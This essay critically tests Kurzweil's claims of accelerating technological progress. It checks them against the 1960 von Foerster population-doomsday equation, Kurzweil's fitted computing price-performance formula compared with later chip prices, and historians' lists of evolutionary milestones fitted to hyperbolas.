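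Kurzweil doesn't regard such speeds as absurd. In his 2001 essay he imagined scientists who had become a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, and wrote that an hour would then bring a century of progress. The speed alone accounts for this, since a million hours is about 114 years. However, this calculation assumes that progress depends only on thinking. An experiment that takes a month would still take a month unless the scientists found a way to simulate it or do without it.

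Bess also argues more generally that exponential processes in the real world exhaust or disrupt themselves. In a nuclear explosion, the number of splitting atoms keeps doubling until the fuel runs out or the blast scatters it. This is correct, but it does not establish when technological growth will stop.

### The forecast of infinite population in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a professor at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that took a growth equation with an exponent above 1 literally. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper became "something of a sensation" (MacEachern, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026), and newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it.

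Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore protect itself better against nature and grow faster. This resembles Kurzweil's feedback, with people in the place of tools. If P is the population, the equation is dP/dt = kP^a, and the three authors fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of a was almost exactly 2. Growth is then hyperbolic, with population inversely proportional to the time remaining before the singularity:

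P = K/(T − t).

Every doubling takes half of the remaining time. The fitted curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the best value for T was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The choice of a particular Friday was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The curve predicted population well for more than thirty years. It gave about 5.6 billion people for the start of 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of schedule then. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives about 11 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists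 predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports an actual population of around 8.3 billion in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a conference about the end of the world that researchers held in Vienna on November 13, 2026.

The underlying trend had changed much earlier. The Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen as saying that population growth reached its highest rate ever in the early 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. The hyperbola required the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to about 3% in 1994. Actual growth was about 2% a year in the 1960s, faster than the curve required, and then slowed. The early lead kept the population on or above the curve for another three decades.

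During that time, people who compared the total with the forecast still found it on course. Umpleby's follow-up article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared in *Science* in 1987. Because a growth rate can change decades before the total looks wrong, the same delay could mislead anyone who checks Kurzweil's trends by asking whether a quantity is still close to its predicted curve.

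Population left the curve because families had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the earlier growth came from medicine, hygiene and better food production, which allowed more children to survive, and not from parents choosing to have more. As child deaths fell and people gained access to contraception and moved to cities, they chose smaller families. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. People changed their behaviour while the population was still far below any physical limit, such as space or food, just as aircraft stopped getting faster while still far below their physical limit.

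The hyperbola may never have described the whole of history, either. Yakovenko re-examined it in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, and began to grow hyperbolically only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030, close to the original date, although the population is no longer heading for one.

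Von Foerster probably did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it, and his larger point was that past data cannot predict systems that adapt and regulate themselves. Von Foerster's paper proposed that society hold the population constant by roughly halving the birth rate. However, when mathematicians and demographers attacked the calculation in letters to *Science*, he and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusions.

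## Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's forecasts for biology, nanotechnology and AI all depend on computing becoming cheaper. His main evidence is a chart of price-performance, the number of calculations per second (cps) that a fixed sum buys after adjusting for inflation. In 2005 he published a formula for the curve, which can now be tested against two decades of later prices.

### Forty-nine machines

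In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines covered all five of his paradigms, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to personal computers with integrated circuits. Even on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling about every year when he wrote.

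Fame is a loose criterion for choosing machines, because a computer can become famous for being new or fast without being good value. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* lists the sources for the 2005 version of the chart, which include enthusiasts' chronologies, museum websites, Moravec's list of processors and back issues of *PC Magazine*. Kurzweil's 2024 chart has stricter criteria. It starts in 1939, covers only programmable computers and shows the best price-performance achieved by each date.

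Moore's law is narrower than Kurzweil's trend. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Price-performance also reflects better computer design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. The economist Nordhaus (2007) found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that this matters, with computer performance growing about 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would imply.

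Kurzweil also explained how a two-year doubling of transistors could double computing power every year. Smaller transistors sit closer together, so signals travel shorter distances and the circuits run faster. In his account, chips had twice as many transistors after two years and ran twice as fast, which made them four times as powerful, the equivalent of doubling each year.

### The fitted formula

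The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives this formula for the curve, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

In 1900 the exponent is zero, so the right-hand side is 6 − 11 = −5 and S is one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 1, the right-hand side is 9.40, and S is about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The first term grows by a factor of 3.4 every century, so S gains more powers of ten each decade than in the decade before. The doubling time of S at any date is 24.6 years divided by the value of the first term at that date.

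| Year | Main technology | cps per $1,000 from the formula | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Electromechanical | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1940 | Relays | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| 1950 | Vacuum tubes | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1960 | Transistors | 32 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | Integrated circuits | 94,000 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | Integrated circuits | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | Integrated circuits | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |

The formula gives average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, matching those Kurzweil reported. He chose its constants to fit twentieth-century data, so its forecasts are a better test. In those forecasts, the doubling time falls below one year in about 2015, and $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate of what simulating a brain requires, in 2023.

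Kurzweil's predictions have sometimes been more optimistic than those from his own formula. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing power at a given cost was already doubling in less than a year, and that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2019. The formula gives about an eighteenth of that for 2019.

### Growth since 2005

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. These figures agree, because an 11,200-fold gain is 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months over the eighteen years to 2023.

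Over the same eighteen years, the formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold, twenty times as much. Its doubling time falls from less than fourteen months to eleven.

Kurzweil's newer data also show how well the formula had worked before. He told Science Friday that the best computer of 1939 managed 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he gave 130 billion for the latest machine on the chart, a Google computer. He said 135 billion on Science Friday, but the difference matters little. Dividing 130 billion by 11,200 gives the value for 2005.

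| Period | Gain in Kurzweil's 2024 data | Doubling time in months | Gain from the formula | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 1.7 trillion-fold | 19.5 | 1.0 trillion-fold | 19.8 |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16.1 | 220,000-fold | 12.2 |

Up to 2005, the formula's average growth rate is almost exactly right. After 2005, computing kept getting cheaper very quickly, and somewhat faster than its earlier average, but without the acceleration Kurzweil had predicted.

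Kurzweil's description of the chart has also changed. In 2001 he stressed that the points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the 2024 book he describes "a roughly straight line", and he told Bessemer that computing had increased by the same amount every year for 80 years. A straight line on a logarithmic scale shows simple exponential growth, which does not support his claim that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

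### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Levels are harder to compare than growth because the comparison depends on which dollars and calculations one counts. A figure of 130 billion calculations per second (cps) per dollar equals 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000, about 1/80 of the formula's value for 2023. But the 2024 chart uses 2023 dollars. If the formula uses dollars from about 2000, its $1,000 is worth about $1,770 in 2023, and the figure rises to about 1/47 of the formula's value. The formula reaches this adjusted level in late 2017, so by this measure computing was about five years behind its projection.

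Computing power per dollar also depends on the length of the numbers being processed. A chip can process many more 8-bit numbers per second than 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit numbers are more precise, but AI programs often work well with the shorter ones. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve, lists speeds and prices for several chips, and a reply to it adds 8-bit figures for Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card. The table compares these figures with the formula.

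| Hardware | Calculations counted | cps per $1,000 | Shortfall | Shortfall after adjusting for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135 times | 76 times |
| Google TPU v5e (estimated price) | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 129 times | 73 times |
| Google computer on Kurzweil's chart | Not stated | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83 times | 47 times |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 times | 15 times |

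Kurzweil's figure is close to the one for Google's TPU v5e, which suggests that he counted calculations on short numbers. This would fit his 2001 essay, whose projections from 2000 onwards assumed the simpler calculations that neural networks use, at no more than a hundredth of the cost of conventional ones. But short numbers then cannot explain the shortfall, because his forecast already allowed for cheaper calculations.

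The forum post plots the AMD card on Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend has continued "essentially unabated". The chart's scale makes that conclusion easy to reach. The formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a card that falls short by a factor of 135 sits only a tenth of the chart's height below the curve.

One reply argues that scarcity was distorting prices. Nvidia reportedly kept 80–90% of the sale price of its leading chips as profit, so at manufacturing cost the same money would buy nearly ten times as much computing. A former chip designer answers that sales also have to fund research for the next chip. AMD, whose card offered the best value in 32-bit calculations, had little room to cut prices, since it made an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. Market price is still the relevant price for Kurzweil's measure, which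 is how much computing a buyer gets for a dollar.

At the rate on Kurzweil's chart, 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $77,000 in 2023. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, the cost will fall to $1,000 in about 2031.

### Whether the curve was ever a double exponential

Nordhaus covers a longer period and more machines than Kurzweil. He compared 253 devices with calculation by hand. He defined one unit of computer power as the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. For the earliest machines he relied on addition times. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975 he used a formula combining several features, and for modern ones he used benchmark tests, which time a computer on a standard set of tasks. His costs include both buying and running the machine.

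Nordhaus found that productivity in computing rose by only about 3% a year until the 1940s, roughly as fast as in the rest of the economy. At that rate it doubles every 23 years. As late as 1946, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events at a contest in Tokyo. The trend had already broken sharply, most likely in 1944. The cost of a calculation fell at a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980, halving every 1.9 years and then every 1.1 years.

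These results support Kurzweil's doubling times of two years and then one for the decades after 1945, but they conflict with his curve for earlier decades. His formula gives a 6,000-fold gain between 1900 and 1940, while growth of 3% a year would give little more than a threefold one. Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, with some estimates differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference. Nordhaus's data look more like a long period of slow progress, followed by electronic computers and very fast growth.

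Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically whether growth had been exponential. They took six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the devices that set new records. They then fitted an equation equivalent to the general feedback equation dW/dt = kW^a, in which growth is exponential if a is 1 and faster than exponential if a is greater than 1. In all six cases a was significantly above 1, so doubling times had been shrinking.

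This supports Kurzweil's claim of past acceleration, but not his particular formula. Because a is above 1, the fitted curves reach infinity at a finite date, but the margins of error were too wide to identify it. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of simple exponentials that meet at a break. Compared with the infinite curve, the pair scored slightly better on five of six measures and the double exponential scored worse on four, but the differences were too small to show which fits best. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so the test covers almost none of the period after Kurzweil made his forecast.

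Kurzweil has not always distinguished exponential growth from other kinds of rapid growth. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed that computing had grown exponentially, Kurzweil replied that in 1967 he had used a computer that cost several million dollars and ran at 0.25 MIPS (million instructions per second), and that he had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS computer for $2,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* points out that Tuomi had never said progress was linear, and was using "exponential" in its strict sense. Kurzweil's two computers show an enormous gain, but two data points are not enough to establish that the growth was exponential.

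### Prices up to 2026

The one-year doubling time, as Kurzweil explained it, required chips to run faster as well as hold more transistors, which suggests why it did not last. In the early 2000s, clock speeds levelled off because faster chips produced more heat than they could withstand. Extra transistors still added computing power, but without an equal gain in speed. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, and graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, later became the standard hardware for AI.

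Several measurements show the slowdown. The former chip designer who replied to the forum post used historical prices to calculate how long each hundredfold gain in speed per dollar took. The gain ending in 2003 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending in 2023 took eleven. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years in data up to early 2017.

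Growth has since been faster than that, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. One of its studies found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. According to its latest figures, updated in November (Epoch AI, 2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

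| Source | Period or hardware | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | 1.9 |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | 1.1 |
| AI Impacts | Up to early 2017 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | Machine-learning GPUs, earlier study | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 2005–2023 | 1.3 |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2026 | 0.9 |

These sources use different measures. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers and counts only the purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. It misses the gain from switching to shorter numbers. Kurzweil's chart probably includes that gain, which would help explain why he reports faster growth than Epoch AI. But chipmakers can switch to shorter numbers only a few times, since a number must have at least one bit.

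Most of the recent improvement has come from more powerful chips, which have also become more expensive. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Google's TPU v6e offers better value than the average chip, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. If an 8-bit calculation counts as eight bit-operations, this is 4.5 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, more than a hundred times as much even after adjusting for inflation.

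Peak speed also overstates what a chip can do in practice, because the processor has to wait for data from memory. The earlier study by Epoch AI found that chips' calculating speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory access speed doubled about every four years. At those rates, calculating speed would rise about 37-fold over twelve years and memory access speed less than eightfold. Programs that move a lot of data therefore gain much less than the price-performance figures imply.

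Price-performance does not account for better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what it costs to run AI models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, much faster than the price of computing, because of better algorithms and economic forces as well as better hardware.

One possible defence of Kurzweil's curve, given in the forum post, is that recent studies cover only the GPU paradigm, and a paradigm slows down as it ages, so the next one could bring computing back to the long-term trend. The post's forecast was roughly a 1,000-fold improvement in price-performance between 2023 and 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold for the same period. For the three years to 2026, the formula gives a tenfold gain, but growth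 of 49% a year gives only 3.3-fold. A new paradigm would therefore have to make up a growing shortfall as well as restore the old rate of growth.

### Rising spending on AI computing

The total computing used for AI has grown much faster than computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Better value from chips accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of about 3.4 came mainly from higher spending, though developers also trained models for longer and used their chips more efficiently.

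According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Dividing this growth by the improvement in computing power per dollar suggests that spending on the chips rose by about 70% a year. The largest known AI data centre now has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $46 billion at the 2023 price in the forum post's table.

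The growth of AI computing is poor evidence for Kurzweil's trend, because a company that buys ten times as many chips gets ten times as much computing even if computing per dollar stays the same. Kurzweil's model does include growing budgets, but he predicts that they will make computing per dollar improve faster and faster. Spending on AI has risen enormously, yet computing per dollar takes nearly twice as long to double as his formula predicts for today.

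Spending also has a limit that price-performance does not. If the cost of the largest training runs rose 3.4-fold every year, it would go from $1 billion to $1 trillion in less than six years. Once budgets stop growing, the computing available for AI can grow only as fast as price-performance and efficiency improve.

Large budgets let some buyers afford a given amount of computing sooner. Kurzweil's milestones refer to what $1,000 buys, but an AI company can spend $1 billion and get a million times as much. That equals about twenty doublings, or 34 years of progress at the current rate. A delay of several years in his price-performance curve therefore affects what an ordinary person can own far more than what the richest companies can build.

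## The chart of evolutionary and technological milestones

Kurzweil's data on computing go back little more than a century. To argue that acceleration is far older than computers, he charted evolutionary and technological milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He called the chart "Countdown to Singularity", and in the 2005 book it accompanies his division of history into six epochs.

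### What the chart plots

Each point on the chart is an event. Its horizontal position gives the number of years before the present, and its height gives the number of years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only 14 between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, with no break between the biological and technological events. Kurzweil concludes that evolution has accelerated all along and that technology continues the same process.

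A line of this slope means that each gap is proportional to the age of the event before it. If the gap is half the age, an event two million years ago is followed by another a million years later, and an event 200 years ago by another a century later. The rate of milestones therefore grows hyperbolically, not exponentially as Kurzweil describes. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) remarks that Kurzweil did not notice that his milestones follow the same kind of curve as y = 1/x, his own example of a mathematical singularity.

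Kurzweil expected readers to object that he had picked the events himself, so he added a second chart combining fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in their events and dates, so the line becomes a thick band, but it has the same slope. A third chart uses 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis obtained by grouping similar events from thirteen lists. Kurzweil says this grouping removes the noise, and the points again fall near a line.

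### How selection can produce the line

Suppose a historian remembers one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago, and so on, with one event for every factor of ten. The first gap is 900 million years, the second 90 million and the third 9 million. Each gap is 0.9 times the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line whatever the events were. With one event for every factor of k, the gap is (1 − 1/k) times the age. A historian who used the same rule in 1900 would have measured ages from that year, so the gaps would have shrunk toward zero as the dates approached 1900.

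The axes alone don't make the line slope. A list with one event every 100 million years would have equal gaps and produce a horizontal line. The line slopes when the listed events get closer together towards the present, either because more happened or because more of the recent events seem worth listing.

Modis chose his canonical milestones by a method close to the imaginary historian's rule. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) sorted 302 dates into time intervals that get longer, on a logarithmic scale, the further back they lie. He chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as a milestone. He says the clusters were visible in the data before he chose the intervals, but a method that looks for one cluster per logarithmic interval will still tend to find milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic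 scale. The smoothness that Kurzweil attributes to the removal of noise therefore comes partly from how Modis chose the intervals.

The table compares the view from 2000 with the view from 1900, using Modis's later milestones. A constant ratio of gap to age gives a straight line.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Gap divided by age in 2000 | Gap divided by age in 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
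| Writing and the wheel | 2,470 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Democracy and city states | 997 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Renaissance and printing | 314 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Modern physics, cars and aircraft | 50 | 0.50 | – |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy | 45 | 0.90 | – |

On a chart covering many powers of ten, either column would look like a line converging on its own present. The last two ratios for 1900 are rather high, which might indicate a later end date. But a list compiled in 1900 would probably have included railways or the telegraph, either of which would have shortened the last gap.

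In The Technium, Kelly also applies his criticism of the knee to this chart. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about thirty years before the present, and found that it put the singularity at "now". Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid", because one cannot extend a line this way on a logarithmic time axis. For forecasting, he recommends plotting the number of years a paradigm shift or the adoption of a technology takes, on a logarithmic scale, against dates on a linear scale. The milestone charts, he wrote, show only that paradigm shifts have accelerated. He is right about the axis, but his answer means that a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" cannot be used to predict when the countdown ends. It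 also leaves open whether the authors' choices produced the acceleration.

### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil's best defense of how the milestones were selected is that many people compiled lists for their own purposes and their lists agree. Modis, who had collected the lists, disputes this in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He writes that all the data came from two of his own articles and that he had not fully succeeded in finding independent sources. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied events without dates, so Modis added the dates. Another list was Modis's own, and the other twelve had strongly influenced it. One came from a biology professor's web page for a class. Kurzweil counted the average of thirteen of the lists as another list, bringing the total to fifteen.

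Most of the lists also cover only part of the period. Palaeontologists list events in the history of life, and archaeologists those in human prehistory. Only Sagan's list runs from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. From the first worms to the early primates, his list has 14 consecutive gaps of 38 to 50 million years, or about one event per day. For the last 4,800 years it has an event roughly every 500 years, or one per second. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling the calendar's slots. The gaps do not shrink within either stretch, and the acceleration comes from the switch from days to seconds.

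Lists by unconnected authors can still share a bias toward recent events, which leave more evidence, have more specialists studying them and matter more to the people who write encyclopaedias. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) observed that the intervals between notable events seem to be shrinking to zero within the next few decades, but he also asked whether this impression was a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. If people keep about as much memory for the last ten years as for the ninety years before that, they will see events converging on the present in any century.

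Some of the acceleration is surely real. Kurzweil notes that 50,000 years ago, technology changed little over a typical thousand years, and archaeologists would have to have missed a great deal for that to be wrong. World population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, also grew faster and faster until the 1960s. This evidence supports acceleration over the last several thousand years, but it has little bearing on whether a single law runs from the first cells to the web. The choice of starting point also matters. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the growth of complexity in the universe slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so a chart of early cosmic history would show deceleration.

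### Modis's peak in complexity

Modis wanted to measure complexity and not only the timing of events. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, then assumed that all his milestones are equally important. If that importance is I, the complexity added by a milestone with a gap ΔT after it is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

When the gap between milestones halves, the added complexity doubles by definition. The calculation does not measure the complexity of a cell or a city. Kurzweil objected that complexity sometimes falls between milestones, as in a mass extinction. Modis answered that the survivors have evolved into something more complex than before by the next milestone.

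Modis then fitted two curves to ΔC, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. One was exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially, peaks and declines. The logistic fit had a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%. The 30% means that if the exponential were correct, random errors would produce a fit at least this poor about 30% of the time, so the data do not rule it out. The bell-shaped curve peaked at milestone 27.89, which Modis placed around 1990. By his account, change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow from then on.

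| Curve | Gaps after the Internet milestone, in years | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 … | All remaining milestones arrive within about 25 years |
| Logistic | 38, 45, 69, 124, 245 … | Milestones become steadily rarer |

Modis's exponential is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. Its gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.1 at each step, so, like Bess's halving intervals, they run out at a finite date, in about 2020. In calendar time it is a hyperbola. Modis regarded this outcome as absurd and took it as a second reason to prefer the logistic curve. (The logistic curve had an odd consequence of its own: from its symmetry, he inferred that the universe was about halfway through its life.)

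The evidence for a peak depends on very few points. Modis's exponential fit implies a gap of about 29 years after the milestone of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, which he dated to 1950. His next milestone, the Internet and the human genome, came after 45 years, and this longer gap bends the curve downwards. But Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer, which arrived in the late 1970s, almost exactly when the fit implies a milestone should fall. Adding it would remove most of the evidence for a slowdown. Apart from Sagan's coarse calendar, Modis's own list was the only source for the twentieth century, and where a recent milestone had a single date, he assigned it an average margin of error.

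Modis acknowledged these weaknesses. He tried the method on thirteen evolutionary transitions compiled by Richard Coren and got a peak around 1860, which he called good agreement but probably fortuitous. In 2006 he wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously, and he widened his forecast to say that milestones would start to become rarer sometime before 2045. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the 1990 peak as a challenge to Kurzweil without mentioning these caveats.

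About twenty years after the original forecast, Modis published an update with the same main title. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This is a fair point against the exponential curve, although Modis both made the forecast and judged what counted as a milestone. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or deep learning.

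In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and counts AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the Internet. His bell-shaped curve now peaks "around our times", and he expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) again concludes that complexity may be at its peak, and compares its path with the rise and fall of the population growth rate. If AI counts as a milestone of the early 2020s, it followed the Internet by less than 30 years. This gap is shorter than both the 38 years he had forecast and the 45 years before the Internet, so on his own list the acceleration had not yet stopped. His estimate of the peak has also moved from about 1990 to the present, much as the date of the singularity, in Kelly's argument, depends on who draws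 the chart.

### The hyperbola and its date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list without knowing of Modis's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, and fits their dates with

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ.

Here tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole period and t* is the date on which the revolutions converge. The best value of α is 2.67 ± 0.15, so each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. The calculated limit t* is 2004 ± 15 years. This is the imaginary historian's rule with a factor of 2.67 instead of ten, and each gap between revolutions is about 0.63 of the time remaining until t*.

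Panov warned that he had no exact method for selecting revolutions and that his formula could not support serious predictions about the distant future or past. He still extended it backwards as a hypothesis, which implied that the chemical evolution before life took five to seven billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. He therefore proposed that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth through space.

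Korotayev combined the two lines of work, first in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and then in the 2025 version. He turned each gap into a rate, in milestones per year, and fitted

y = C/(t* − t)^β.

| List | C | β | Date of singularity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones, as used by Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's revolutions | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

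R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. An ordinary exponential in calendar time had an R² of only 0.2755 on Modis's list. Since β is almost exactly 1 in both cases, the curves are simple hyperbolas, like the one von Foerster fitted to world population.

Korotayev admits that he seriously doubted the milestones until he saw how closely the two results agreed. Modis used Western works in English, while most of Panov's 30 references were Russian, and the two men had no source in common. Their lists also differ widely between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. These differences are better evidence of independence than Kurzweil's fifteen lists provide. However, both men set out to find major turning points from the distant past to the present. If people generally do this by choosing about one event each time the interval left before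 the present halves, C will be close to 2 and β close to 1 on any such list.

The high R² is also weak evidence for the date of the singularity. Modis's rates span more than eight powers of ten, so a gap can be 20% or 30% off the curve without changing R² much. Refitting the hyperbola to his milestones with β fixed at 1 and other dates for the singularity gives the following results.

| Assumed date | R² |
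|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |

Moving the singularity date by a few decades barely changes the gap after the first cells or the first stone tools. Only the milestones of the last few centuries can distinguish these dates, and authors disagree most about those. Panov's method gave 2004 for nearly the same list that Korotayev dates to 2027. Korotayev attributes the close match between his two dates and von Foerster's largely to coincidence.

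Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point after which the pace of global evolution slows in the long term, not as a date when anything becomes infinite, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. He notes that population followed the same kind of curve but left it decades before its predicted singularity, and he cites studies suggesting that economic growth and innovation have slowed since the 1970s. The analogy with population is reasonable, but the fitted curve itself only accelerates, so the case for a slowdown depends on this other evidence. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, takes similar calculations to mean that civilisation will reach a crucial branching point around the middle of the century.

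People can now check some of the curve's predictions. Korotayev's equation for Modis's list predicts that, after the Internet in 1995, further milestones would come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the Industrial Revolution. Modis has counted one, AI. A defender of the curve could divide the recent progress of AI into four milestones, and no agreed rule would forbid it.

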